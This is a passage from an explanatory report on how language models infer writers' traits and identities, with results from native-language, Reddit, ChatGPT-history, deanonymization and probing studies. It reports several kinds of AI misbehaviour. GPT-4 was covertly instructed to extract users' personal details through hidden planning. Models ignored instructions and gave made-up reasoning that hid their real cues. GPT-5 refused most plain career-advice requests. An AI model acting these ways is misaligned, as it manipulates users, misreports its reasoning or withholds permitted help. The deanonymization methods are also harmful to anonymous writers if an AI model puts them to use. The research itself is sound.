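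Performance also depends on the kind of text. Utami and Sasano gave Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, research abstracts published up to 2015, along with one example for each of eight groups, including American and British English. The model identified the correct group 37.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for always guessing the same group. It leaned heavily toward "American English", as one might expect with polished prose. After training on 1,600 other abstracts, it reached 72.8%, so the abstracts contained far more evidence than the model had used before this training.

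### Misleading names and stereotypes

A model can guess a writer's first language from an essay's content, such as a mention of Milan or an Italian breakfast, instead of from the writer's English. Uluslu, Kew and colleagues tested how much these topical cues matter in *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition* (2025). They added short endings to essays by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers. Some endings were signatures, such as an Italian name with the address of a language school in Milan. Others were stereotypes without names, such as a remark about drinking espresso at the bar every morning. The researchers prompted the models to disregard names, addresses and cultural references.

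The models didn't comply. The table gives Llama 3.3 70B's macro-F1 scores in percent. With four equally common languages, random guessing would score about 25.

| Ending added to the essay | Asked directly | Names and places removed first | Multi-agent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5 | 96.4 | 73.7 |
| Signature that fits the writer | 100.0 | 96.0 | 74.6 |
| Misleading signature | 24.6 | 95.6 | 73.2 |
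| Misleading stereotype | 31.0 | 28.3 | 73.1 |

Kimi K2, a larger open model, fell just as far, from 93.9 to 23.0 with a misleading signature and 20.1 with a misleading stereotype. The models' written reasoning consistently left out the signature's influence. It often included made-up grammatical rules to support the answer the signature suggested, which is another reason to distrust justifications like GPT-4's.

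A signature from Milan is good evidence that the writer speaks Italian, so a guesser would be right to use it if allowed. The experiment shows that models don't reliably follow an instruction to ignore such evidence. Removing names and places from the unmodified essays barely changed the score, so the experiment doesn't show that the models depend on names in ordinary essays. Stereotypes are harder to remove, since a sentence about espresso or siestas may not contain a name.

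The researchers addressed this by dividing the work among four "agents", each the same language model with a different prompt. One lists errors of syntax, one lists wrong or misspelled words, and one lists odd idioms and literal translations. None of these three is told that the goal is to identify a first language. The fourth agent receives only their lists, not the essay, and chooses the language. An Italian address should never reach the fourth agent, because it is not an error.

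This made the results much more stable. With a misleading signature, the multi-agent system scored 73.2, compared with 24.6 for asking directly. But it scored 23 points lower than asking directly on unmodified essays, and it mislabeled many Italian essays as Spanish or French. The list of idioms alone scored 70.9, so the other two agents added little. On Write & Improve, the system was again more stable but less accurate, scoring 62.2 on unmodified essays and 58.3 with misleading stereotypes. Uluslu and colleagues argue that the lower scores are more realistic, because the essays' own cultural references may inflate the higher ones. That may partly explain the drop, but the system also discards everything about a writer's English that isn't an error.

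### After a chatbot has edited the text

How much does a writer's English reveal once the errors are gone? Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, took 450 Write & Improve essays by speakers of nine languages and edited them to different degrees. They masked names, nationalities and foreign words, then asked GPT-4o to identify the first language. One Hindi speaker's phrase shows what each kind of editing did:

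| Version | The phrase | Accuracy on all essays |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "searches the way how to learn english" | 88.9% |
| Minimal corrections by a human expert | "searches for the way to learn English" | 85.1% |
| Grammar correction by a chatbot | "searches for ways to learn English" | 64.9% |
| Paraphrase by a chatbot | "seeks ways to improve their skills" | 28.7% |

Correcting the errors lowered accuracy by only about four points, so most of the evidence was in word choice, phrasing and the way writers build an argument. The Hindi speaker, for example, kept introducing points with "As we know". The chatbot removed much of this evidence even when the prompt asked only for better grammar, because it also rewrote sentences that were already correct. On paraphrased essays, GPT-4o often guessed "Spanish" when it was unsure, which inflates its 48% accuracy on essays by Spanish speakers.

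Utami and Sasano looked for the same effect in published writing, using trained classifiers to identify authors' first languages from 1,200 abstracts spanning three periods. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 72.8% for papers published up to 2015 to 65.0% for 2016–2022 and 63.3% for 2023–2025. The first drop was statistically significant, but the second, which coincides with the spread of chatbots, was small enough to be due to chance. Utami and Sasano suggest that English had already become more uniform as machine translation improved after 2016.

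The decline varied between languages. The F1 score for Japanese fell from 0.76 to 0.46, while the score for Chinese barely changed, from 0.88 in the first period to 0.87 in the last. The labels are uncertain because the researchers inferred first languages from authors' names and the countries where they worked. Changes in research topics could also have affected the scores, since the classifiers used the full titles and abstracts.

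In a clearer test of what chatbots can do, GPT-4o rewrote the abstracts from before 2016, using prompts that ranged from light proofreading to a full rewrite for fluency. Qwen3-14B's average F1 score fell from 0.73 to 0.46, a larger drop than between the first and last periods. Few researchers have a chatbot rewrite every abstract, so this drop is closer to an upper limit on chatbots' current effect than to an estimate of it.

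Messages to chatbots may keep more of these traces than published prose does. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct an email has to show it the uncorrected version, and people have little reason to polish their questions.

### Exam essays and two-line messages

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, has fixed on a user's supposed native language, and some models give worse answers to non-native writers, so a wrong guess about a chatbot user can matter. But the accuracy figures for exam essays are weak evidence of how often models guess wrong in chats.

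One difference is length. When Zhang and Salle gave GPT-4 only the opening of each essay, accuracy rose with the length of the opening, up to about 1,250 characters. With fewer than 100 characters, the models often refused to guess for lack of evidence. The invented message about child benefit has 160 characters. In the 2017 competition, a simple word-counting classifier scored 71.1% on essays but 54.6% on transcripts of speech that averaged 90 words, though speech also differs from writing in other ways. Uluslu and colleagues found that the probability method often improved most between 50 and 150 words, already far more than two lines.

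Exam essays also come with a short list of equally common first languages, and these starting odds affect the inference, as they do for gender. If a text's cues are 50 times as likely from a native Spanish speaker as from anyone else, the writer is 83% likely to be a native Spanish speaker when Spanish is one of eleven equally common first languages. That falls to about 51% when one chatbot user in 50 speaks Spanish as a first language. A model also has to consider that the user may be a native English speaker, an answer that Zhang and Salle's main test did not allow.

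Casual typing weakens the cues to a writer's first language. A missing article in an exam essay suggests a first language without articles, but native speakers also drop articles in chat, as in "need quick recipe for dinner", and leave typos they would correct in an exam. A fluent non-native speaker may make no revealing error in a two-line message.

Other features of chats make the task easier. Exam candidates answer set questions, while chatbot users bring up their own lives and may mention a price in pesos, a visa or a grandmother in Naples. These topical cues can reveal a first language even when the English is perfect, and they accumulate over a long conversation. They can also mislead, because a person who asks about a visa for Italy probably isn't Italian.

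## How accurately language models guess a writer's traits when asked

A classical profiler must be trained on hundreds or thousands of labeled texts for each trait, but anyone can paste text into a language model and ask about the writer's traits. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) reported the first broad test of how accurate the answers are.

### Reddit profiles labeled by readers

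The study covered 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and eight traits: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. Nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, read each person's comments and gave three ranked guesses for each trait. A model may need only a small clue. In one example, which the researchers invented to resemble the real comments, a commuter complains about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 answered Melbourne, a city known for that maneuver.

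GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%), place of birth (92.7%) and relationship status (91.5%), followed by location (86.2%), age (78.3%), occupation (71.6%), education (67.8%) and income (62.5%). An exact age counted as correct if it was within five years. Accuracy rose with model size, from 51% for the smallest Llama 2 model to 66% for the largest. Refusal rates were 0% for the OpenAI and Meta models, 2.8% for Anthropic's and 10.7% for Google's.

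These scores measure agreement with human readers, because nobody asked the Reddit users about themselves. The researchers read the comments, recorded their conclusions about each person, and rated their certainty from 1 to 5. The test kept only labels with a certainty of at least 3. It included 1,066 of the 4,160 possible labels (eight traits for each of 520 people), or about a quarter. The 85.5% therefore applies only to traits that a careful reader could already make out.

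The test also marks GPT-4 as correct when it makes the same mistake as the researchers, such as when a man's comments lead both to take him for a woman. The classifier and the players in the Dutch guessing game sometimes shared this kind of mistake.

Some of the text was also very revealing. The researchers drew comments from 381 forums where people were likely to mention personal details. They gave about a quarter of their labels the lowest difficulty rating, which covers explicit statements that require no inference, such as a writer calling himself an entrepreneur. But explicit disclosure can't account for all the correct guesses. GPT-4 still got 55% of locations right after a commercial tool had deleted the place names it detected. The readers had also seen the name of each forum, which the models had not. They depended on that name for 51 labels, as with a forum about Houston, and GPT-4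 worked out many of these from the comments alone.

GPT-4 may also have been trained on the comments and memorized who wrote them. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memorization, where a model reproduces something from its training data, from inference, where it derives a trait from the text in front of it. Staab and colleagues checked for memorization by giving models the start of 720 longer comments and asking for the rest. All the close matches were text that appears in many places online, such as web addresses and well-known jokes. This makes word-for-word recall unlikely, although the team could not run the check on Claude. It doesn't rule out that the models learned, less exactly, how particular people write.

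Staab and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on a dataset with better labels, from the 2018 PAN competition. It contained 100 tweets by each of 1,900 people, half of them women. GPT-4 identified the gender of 90.2% without any training examples. The best text-only entry in the competition had trained on 3,000 people and scored 82.2%, though on a different sample.

In their last experiment, GPT-4 acted as a friendly chatbot with hidden instructions to find out the user's location, age and sex. After each message, it wrote hidden notes on what it had learned and planned a reply to draw out more. A second copy of GPT-4 played the users, based on 20 invented profiles, and was instructed not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot correctly guessed 60.3% of locations, 49.6% of ages and 67.9% of sexes.

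The location score is high given how many places there are to choose from, while 67.9% on sex is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. The researchers used simulated users because testing the chatbot on real people would have been unethical, and neither figure transfers to real people. When GPT-4 plays a 40-year-old woman, it relies on its own associations with such women, and the chatbot guessing her traits shares those associations. The experiment shows that an operator could build such a chatbot with the models of 2023, but it doesn't measure how often the chatbot would succeed with real people.

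### Dating profiles and the Brier score

*Language Models Model Us* used dating profiles from the site OkCupid in 2012, with labels that the writers had provided themselves. GPT-3.5 read about 300 words by each person and then had to answer a question such as "Is the author of the preceding text male or female?" with one of the options. The experimenters recorded its top choice and the probability it gave to every option.

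| Trait | Accuracy, constant guess | Accuracy, GPT-3.5 | Brier score, population shares | Brier score, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Education | 55.6% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Age (30 and under, or over 30) | 53.2% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 |

For one person, the Brier score is

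B = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²

where pₖ is the probability the model gave to option k, and yₖ is 1 for the true option and 0 for the others. Suppose that the model says 80% woman and 20% man. If the writer is a woman, the score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. If the writer is a man, it is (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28. Complete certainty scores 0 when right and 2 when wrong, and an even split between two options always scores 0.5. The figures in the table are averages over all the writers.

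Unlike accuracy, the Brier score therefore gets worse when a model is overconfident. On age, GPT-3.5 was right more often than a constant guess (66% against 53.2%), but its Brier score was slightly worse than the 0.50 it would have got by answering "50-50" every time. A model that was always certain, and right 66% of the time, would score 0.68. GPT-3.5 did better than that, but it was still much too confident.

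When GPT-3.5 guessed sexual orientation, it ignored the base rate and labeled many straight writers as gay or bisexual. Of every 100 writers, 93 were straight, and the model labeled 67 of the 100 correctly. Even if all 67 were straight, it mislabeled the other 26 straight writers as gay or bisexual. Only seven in 100 writers were gay or bisexual, so at least about four in five of those given these labels were straight.

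The two baselines for orientation are inconsistent, however. If 93% of the writers were straight, giving the population shares as probabilities would produce a Brier score of about 0.13, not 0.29. GPT-3.5's score, which improved to 0.18 after a correction for overconfidence, is therefore weak evidence that it detected anything about orientation. The accuracy figures for gender, education and ethnicity are more convincing, because they beat the constant guess by more than 20 points. Most of the experiments used about 300 profiles, so each accuracy could be off by four or five points.

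People write dating profiles to describe themselves, which should make their traits easier to guess. To test this for gender, the experimenters dropped every profile that contained any of a list of words giving the author's gender away. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell only from 90% to 88%. It still guessed gender with 80% accuracy from student essays on set topics, which were too recent to be in its training data. The ten-point drop could be because the topics were less personal or because GPT-3.5 hadn't seen the essays before. In a brief comparison, GPT-4 was not clearly better than GPT-3.5, though it was on the Reddit profiles.

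### ChatGPT histories, politics and social media

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) tested whether a model could guess users' traits from their real ChatGPT histories. The study collected the complete histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with each person's age band, gender and country. Llama 3.3 70B first removed messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then guessed the traits from the remaining messages.

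The table gives weighted F1, the average of the groups' F1 scores weighted by group size. The trained classifier used simple features of the text.

| Trait | Constant guess | Trained classifier | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age, in four bands | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Country was probably the easiest trait to guess because the filter did not target statements about places, and because Portuguese points strongly to Brazil. The model's accuracy on gender works out to about 76%, compared with 66% for guessing that every writer is a man, which is a smaller gain than the F1 scores suggest.

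The model recognized 89% of the men but only half of the women, and it placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age band. It mistook about half of the Pakistani users for other nationalities, often American or British. In its explanations, it treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man and fluent English as a sign that the user was American. Such explanations can be false, as GPT-4's remarks on learners' spelling mistakes were, but these match the model's errors.

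Zaman and Garimella also report that the model often settled on the right gender within the first 5% of a person's history. This is weak evidence of accuracy for men, since a model that always guesses "man" is right about every man from the first message. For women, the model needed a median of 20% of the history.

The wording of the question can encourage or discourage such defaults. *Language Models Model Us* required GPT-3.5 to pick an option. In one test prompt, *GraphProfiler* (2026) tells the model to answer "Unknown" if the texts don't support an inference, and not to guess from stereotypes. Accuracy under the two kinds of prompt is not comparable, because a model that is allowed to answer "Unknown" can skip the hard cases.

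Political views are a different kind of trait because people often hide them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked GPT-4o whether writers were Republicans or Democrats. The writers were 3,511 Debate.org users who had named their party and about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments had been popular in a conservative or a Democratic forum. The researchers left out the comments from those two forums. The two parties were about equally common, so random guessing would give a macro-F1 of 0.5.

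GPT-4o did only a little better than chance when guessing from a single text on a nonpolitical topic, scoring 0.606 on Reddit. Taking a majority vote over the texts about which it was most confident raised its score on nonpolitical topics to 0.799 on Reddit and 0.685 on Debate.org. On both sites, its score rose with its confidence, from about chance for its least confident guesses to above 0.8 for its most confident ones.

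Some of the texts labeled "nonpolitical" covered political topics. The Debate.org category for health included arguments about abortion, and the one for economics included the minimum wage. Arguing against abortion nearly reveals a writer's party. Scores were lower for sports, music, fashion and movies, though mentions of Tesla or Taylor Swift gave GPT-4o some clues. Its accuracy remained strong under a stricter filter for political content. The larger limitation is that all the writers had declared a party or were popular in a partisan forum, so the model was never tested on identifying people with no firm allegiance.

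Two other studies gave models more than text. In Yu, Simón and Wilson's *The Neighborhood*, 262 people spent at least five minutes on a simulated social network, where they could fill in a profile, post, comment, like and follow. GPT-4o then guessed the traits of those who agreed to it. It guessed gender correctly 78% of the time and age group 43% of the time, and it tended to underestimate people's ages. Some participants had put false information in their profiles, and others had stated their region outright.

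Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, only the X usernames of 1,384 survey participants and let them look up the accounts. Both models were more than 50% accurate on age, gender and social class, but only GPT-4o was on politics. The researchers call this well above chance, but always answering "25 to 64" for age would probably also have exceeded 50%, because that was one of the four age groups and the median age in the original survey was 33. In a small side experiment with invented accounts, the models guessed gender about as well for suspended accounts, which show only a name and a picture, as for the others, so they may have been relying on first names, as Burger and colleagues' classifier did.

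Gender is the trait that most of these studies share. The table lists the results that rest mainly on text.

| Text | Model | Source of the labels | Accuracy | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | GPT-4 | Readers' judgments | 97.8% | Not given |
| 100 tweets per person | GPT-4 | PAN competition data | 90.2% | 50% |
| Dating profiles | GPT-3.5 | The writers | 86% | 50.4% |
| Student essays | GPT-3.5 | Essay collection | 80% | Not given |
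| ChatGPT histories | Llama 3.3 70B | The users' records | 76% | 66% |

Models scored highest in the only test where readers supplied the labels, and lowest in the only one that used real messages to a chatbot. The studies differ in too many ways to say how much each difference matters. A lack of text does not explain the lowest score, though, because the ChatGPT histories had accumulated over months. Realistic accuracy for gender is probably 75% to 90%, depending on the text, rather than 98%.

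Age is harder to guess, and general-purpose models have improved on older methods least for this trait. On the ChatGPT histories, Llama was only slightly more accurate than the trained classifier. On Reddit posts, Yu and colleagues found that a small model trained for the task put 66% of writers in the right age group. GPT-4o got 41% right, though they tested it on only 100 posts.

The 2026 studies of ChatGPT histories, politics and social media tested only models from 2024, so newer ones may well do better. The clearest measurements of the strongest models of late 2026 are for a harder task, naming the writer.

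### Naming the author

A model can guess the gender of a writer it has no information about, because it needs only general patterns in how women and men write. To name the writer, it needs information about that particular person, which must come from its training or from a web search.

*Language Models Model Us* mentions an early case in which a version of GPT-4 named the blogger Gwern from a 300-word comment with 92% confidence. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported, in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, that Claude Opus 4.7 had named her from 125 words of an unpublished column. It also recognized her from a school progress report and her college application essay. Stevens, a self-described minor internet personality, got the same result in *Claude knows who you are* (2026). Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist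 Megan McArdle, who found that the amount of text Claude needed varied by genre. It took 1,132 words of her unpublished science fiction but as few as 124 words of a eulogy for her mother.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify the author of a single text with no web access and no list of candidates. The largest collection was 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so a model could not have memorized who wrote which one. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of the reviews. For recent Reddit comments, it gave the right username 31% of the time, and 69% of the time for people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year.

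Whether the model could identify a writer depended mostly on its prior exposure to them. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 only each person's name and asked how familiar it was with them. It later identified 92% of the stories by authors it had said it knew well, and none of the 91 stories by authors it did not know. Piper saw the same pattern on a small scale. Claude failed to name friends of hers who had published little, though it sometimes named others in their circle.

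Confidence predicted accuracy well here, as it did for political views. On the public texts, when Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or higher, it was right 87% of the time. Someone trying to expose anonymous writers could ignore the low-confidence answers and act on the rest.

The models in these studies may have recognized people partly by what they wrote about, rather than by style alone. A review reveals its writer's specialty and opinions, and Desai and colleagues found that cues in the content survived when an AI paraphrased a text. The system in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) relied mainly on such content. It summarized what 338 users of the forum Hacker News had revealed about their careers, interests and circumstances, then searched the web for people who fit. It correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave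 were right. All of these users had linked their accounts to their real names, and the researchers removed the links for the test. People who try to stay anonymous would probably be harder to find.

A trait test on prolific public writers may partly measure whether the model recognizes them. A model that recognizes Kelsey Piper's writing, for example, doesn't need to infer her gender from her prose. Staab and colleagues' check would not detect this, because a model can recognize a writer from a comment that was not in its training data. Tests on private writing by people with little published work, such as the ChatGPT histories, are less prone to this problem and better represent most chatbot users.

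## Do models represent the user unasked? The evidence from probes

A model that guesses a writer's gender when asked may not have formed an estimate before the question. The third of the four claims is that models form such estimates without being asked. Testing it requires examining a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads, usually with a linear probe.

### How a linear probe works

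A linear probe is much like the classifier that Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni used on books, except that it takes activations instead of word frequencies. For gender, it calculates

p(woman) = σ(θ · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the list of activations for one token at one layer, θ is the list of weights, and θ · x is the weighted sum. The function σ turns that sum into a probability. A sum of 0 becomes 50%, a sum of 1 becomes 73%, and higher sums give probabilities closer to 100%.

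Researchers train the probe on texts by people whose gender they know and leave the language model unchanged. They then measure the probe's accuracy on texts they held back from training.

High accuracy means that the activations contain information about the trait, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. But some of the accuracy may come from what the probe itself learned in training. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes extracted a lot even from random features. To account for this, Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), train a second probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can only memorize. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. If a probe scores 97% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, its selectivity is only 7 points, and memorization could explain much of its success.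 Linear probes tend to be more selective than complex ones, which is one reason to prefer them. Memorization is a smaller worry for user traits, because Hewitt and Liang labeled words, which recur in new sentences, whereas whole conversations don't recur. A probe that had only memorized its training conversations would fail on new ones.

A more serious problem is that the text itself may reveal the trait. Suppose every woman in a dataset mentions her husband and no man does. The activations will almost certainly encode the word "husband", and a probe can learn to predict gender from that word even if the model has not inferred the user's gender.

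A probe's accuracy also doesn't show whether the model uses the information in its answers. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a low score is only weak evidence that the information is missing, because it might be at another token or in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

### Probes on role-played users

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta with 5,120 activations per token at each layer. They found no suitable dataset of real conversations with labeled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generate 13,900 conversations. Each simulated user was assigned an age group, gender, education level or socioeconomic status. The prompts told the models to make the trait show, with instructions such as "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's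 gender." The age prompts allowed the user to state an age, and about a third of the education prompts suggested mentioning a diploma or degree.

The team trained two sets of probes, which differ in where they take their activations from:

- Reading probes use the end of a line that the team added after the user's last message, such as "I think the gender of this user is". They were right for 94% to 98% of held-out conversations, depending on the trait.
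- Control probes use the end of the user's last message, with nothing added. They were right for 91% to 96%.

Only the control probes provide evidence on whether the model has an estimate unasked, because they read its activations at the end of the user's message, when nobody has asked about the user's gender. Reading probes use activations computed after an added line that is in effect a question, so the natural next word is the answer. When the team had the model complete a similar line, it named the right gender 86% of the time. A reading probe may therefore be detecting an answer that the model is about to give.

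Reading probes can still show that a model has an estimate when it refuses to give one. When the team asked about the user's gender in an ordinary message, Llama-2-Chat declined to guess in 88% of conversations and named the right gender in only 10%. The reading probe was right for 94% of the same conversations. In one example, the model's middle layers favored the correct gender as the next word, but the last two layers replaced it.

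The difference between the two sets of probes was larger on real writing. The team gave Llama-2-Chat five comments by each of 3,044 Reddit users and applied the gender probes without retraining them. The reading probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on women and men) of 0.85 and the control probe 0.70, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Perhaps the added line leads the model to work out a gender that it would otherwise encode only weakly. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the control probe failed to generalize because its training conversations contained no requests of this kind.

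They also tried the reading probes on 19 volunteers, in a dashboard that showed people the chatbot's estimates of them. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because always answering "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right about 86% of the time. All 19 volunteers had a university degree, nearly all were aged 18 to 34, and 11 were women.

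Chen and colleagues then tested whether changing the activations changes the answers, a method called steering. They took a probe's weights as a direction and repeatedly added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote its reply:

new activations = x + N × θ

N sets the strength of the steering. They steered the model toward opposite groups, such as "woman" and "man", on 30 questions per trait, and GPT-4 then judged which answer was for which group. When the steering used the control probes' directions, GPT-4 was right on 93% to 100% of the questions, compared with 50% for guessing. For example, the model offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii without steering, but claimed there were no direct flights when steered toward low socioeconomic status.

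These directions can change what the model writes. But pushing the activations toward "low status" doesn't show that the model had already represented the user's status. Whether it had depends on what the control probes detect in unaltered activations.

### The wording floor

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested how much of the probes' accuracy the text alone could explain. He trained simple classifiers on the same conversations, using only the frequencies of words, word pairs and sequences of two to four characters. The wording floor is the accuracy of these classifiers, which had no access to a language model.

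Garg compares each probe with this floor and with a ceiling, the highest accuracy possible from the full text. The space between them is the headroom:

headroom = ceiling − floor

share of headroom recovered = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A share of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple classifier, and a share of 1 means it does as well as anything could. Nobody knows the highest possible score for these conversations, so Garg sets it to 1.

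| Trait | Constant guess | Wording floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The reading probe for gender is right 94% of the time, well above a constant guess but only two points above the 92% reached with word and letter counts alone. That gain is a quarter of the eight points left to gain over the counts, and it could be chance, since two points is only about ten of the 480 test conversations. The control probe reaches 91%, one point below the counts.

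All four control probes score below the floor. The shortfall is larger than the floor's margin of error for age and education, but not for gender and socioeconomic status. A probe can do worse than word counts because it uses the activations of a single token, while the word-count classifier uses every word. The classifier did about as well when Garg gave it only the user's side of the conversation, so the cues are in what the role-played users write.

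Chen and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Accuracy generally rose from layer to layer, which suggested to them that the probes were not simply picking up the conversation's text. But in the earliest layers, a token's activations mostly represent the token itself, and later layers add information from the words before it. Accuracy would therefore rise even if the layers only gathered the telltale words in one place.

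The floor is lower when the test conversations come from a different source. Garg trained a classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat. It scored 0.90 for socioeconomic status, 0.88 for age and 0.76 for gender. (The released data has no Llama-2-Chat conversations for education.) He concludes that the classifier relies partly on the style of the model that wrote the conversation. The results for age and socioeconomic status are consistent with this, because classifiers trained on Llama-2-Chat's own conversations scored higher, at 0.93 for age and 0.97 for socioeconomic status. For gender, training on Llama-2-Chat's conversations raised the score only from 0.76 to 0.77, so the women and men it invented seem to have been harder to tell apart.

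This test would leave a probe more room to outperform word counts, but Garg reports no probe scores for it. The nearest substitute is the Reddit experiment, where the reading probe scored 0.85 on real comments. Word counts scored 0.76 between two chatbots' conversations, which should be an easier transfer. This suggests that the model adds something beyond the words themselves once it has the line about the user's gender. The control probe's score of 0.70 gives no similar evidence. The comparison is rough because nobody has measured how well word counts alone do on the Reddit comments.

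Garg's results leave open whether Llama-2-Chat has a user model. They show only that these accuracy scores are not evidence of one, because the conversations were designed to reveal the traits and high accuracy was possible either way.

He argues that settling it would take data in which the wording doesn't cue the trait. Taken literally, this is too strict, since a model can't infer a trait from a text with no cues. The cues only need to be ones that a simple classifier can't learn from the probe's training data. Garg's analysis of a different claim, that models represent whether a statement is true, shows how this can work. A word-counting classifier trained on statements comparing numbers was right 49% of the time on statements about Spanish translations, no better than chance. Probes given the same training and test statements were right 97% of the time. Since the wording had changed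 completely, the probes must have relied on something the model contributed.

### Names, jobs and sports

Before Garg's study came out, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) had applied this kind of test to user traits in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*. They trained probes on messages in which users state their traits, then tested them on messages that contain only indirect cues. The study covered four open models: Magistral 24B from France, Qwen3 14B from China, and GPT-OSS 20B and the much smaller OLMo2-1B from the United States.

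The training set had 2,500 messages in which the user disclosed a gender, race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor). Each also mentioned someone with different traits, as in "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich." A probe that only detected the word "rich" would get this user's class wrong. Another 500 messages disclosed nothing, and a quarter of all the messages were in languages other than English. The activations came from the last token of the message, with no added line about the user, so these probes measure what the model computes unasked.

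On held-out disclosures, the probes had an average AUC of at least 0.99 for the three larger models and 0.92 for OLMo. AUC is, for example, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen woman a higher "woman" score than a randomly chosen man, so guessing would get 0.5. A classifier using only word counts could probably do well here too, since the users state their traits.

The indirect cues are more informative. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti wrote 25 short messages, such as "My name's Connor, nice to meet you", for each of the most common American first names for women and men. The gender probe for Magistral distinguished women's names from men's with an AUC of 0.989. The race probe scored 0.984 on last names most common among Black or White Americans.

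They then wrote messages mentioning each of 50 occupations, such as "I work as a nanny, preparing healthy meals and snacks for the children." They compared the probes' output with official US figures for each occupation's share of women and hourly wage. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the probe ranks the occupations in the same order as the official figures and 0 means no relationship.

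| Model | Gender probe and share of women | Class probe and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.866 | 0.396 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.823 | 0.701 |
| Magistral 24B | 0.785 | 0.430 |

The models' associations with gender match the makeup of the workforce closely, and their associations with class match it less closely. The probes also agreed with popular stereotypes. In an earlier survey, 398 Americans rated how strongly they associated 59 items, including sports, foods, clothes and vehicles, with each gender, race and class. GPT-OSS's probes put about 80% of pairs of items in the same order as the respondents did for gender and race, and 68% for class; chance would give 50% in each case. For class, the probes were barely better than chance on clothes and music.

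OLMo's training text is public, so the researchers could look for the source of these associations. They took up to a thousand passages about each job or sport and had GPT-5 label the gender of the person doing it. The share of women in the passages correlated with OLMo's gender score at 0.795 for jobs and 0.776 for sports. Models probably associate nannies with women because the people who wrote the training text usually made the same association.

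Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also steered the models along the race, gender and class directions. They asked whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria, whether the user's name was Luna or Max, and whether the user lived in Manhattan or the South Bronx. As the steering got stronger, the answers moved steadily from one option to the other, so the directions do affect guesses about the user. But the researchers explicitly asked for those guesses, so the test doesn't show that the directions affect answers to ordinary requests.

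### Career advice from GPT-5

To look for effects on ordinary advice, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked GPT-OSS and GPT-5, a commercial OpenAI model, to choose between a stereotypically male job and a stereotypically female one for the user, using 200 such pairs. In one version, users stated their gender, as in "As a man, should I try being a doctor or a nurse?" In the other, users didn't state their gender, but the system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions) listed a sport they played, imitating the memory features of commercial chatbots.

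GPT-5 declined more than 98% of the requests that stated a gender and asked for more context instead. When a request mentioned only a sport, it answered, and its advice varied with the sport. According to the paper's text, it recommended the stereotypically male job 82.7% of the time for sports associated with men and 62.5% of the time for sports associated with women, a difference of 20 points. However, the chart's caption describes the figures as the share of "stereotypical" recommendations, which could mean that 62.5% is the share of stereotypically female jobs recommended for women's sports. The difference would then be 45 points.

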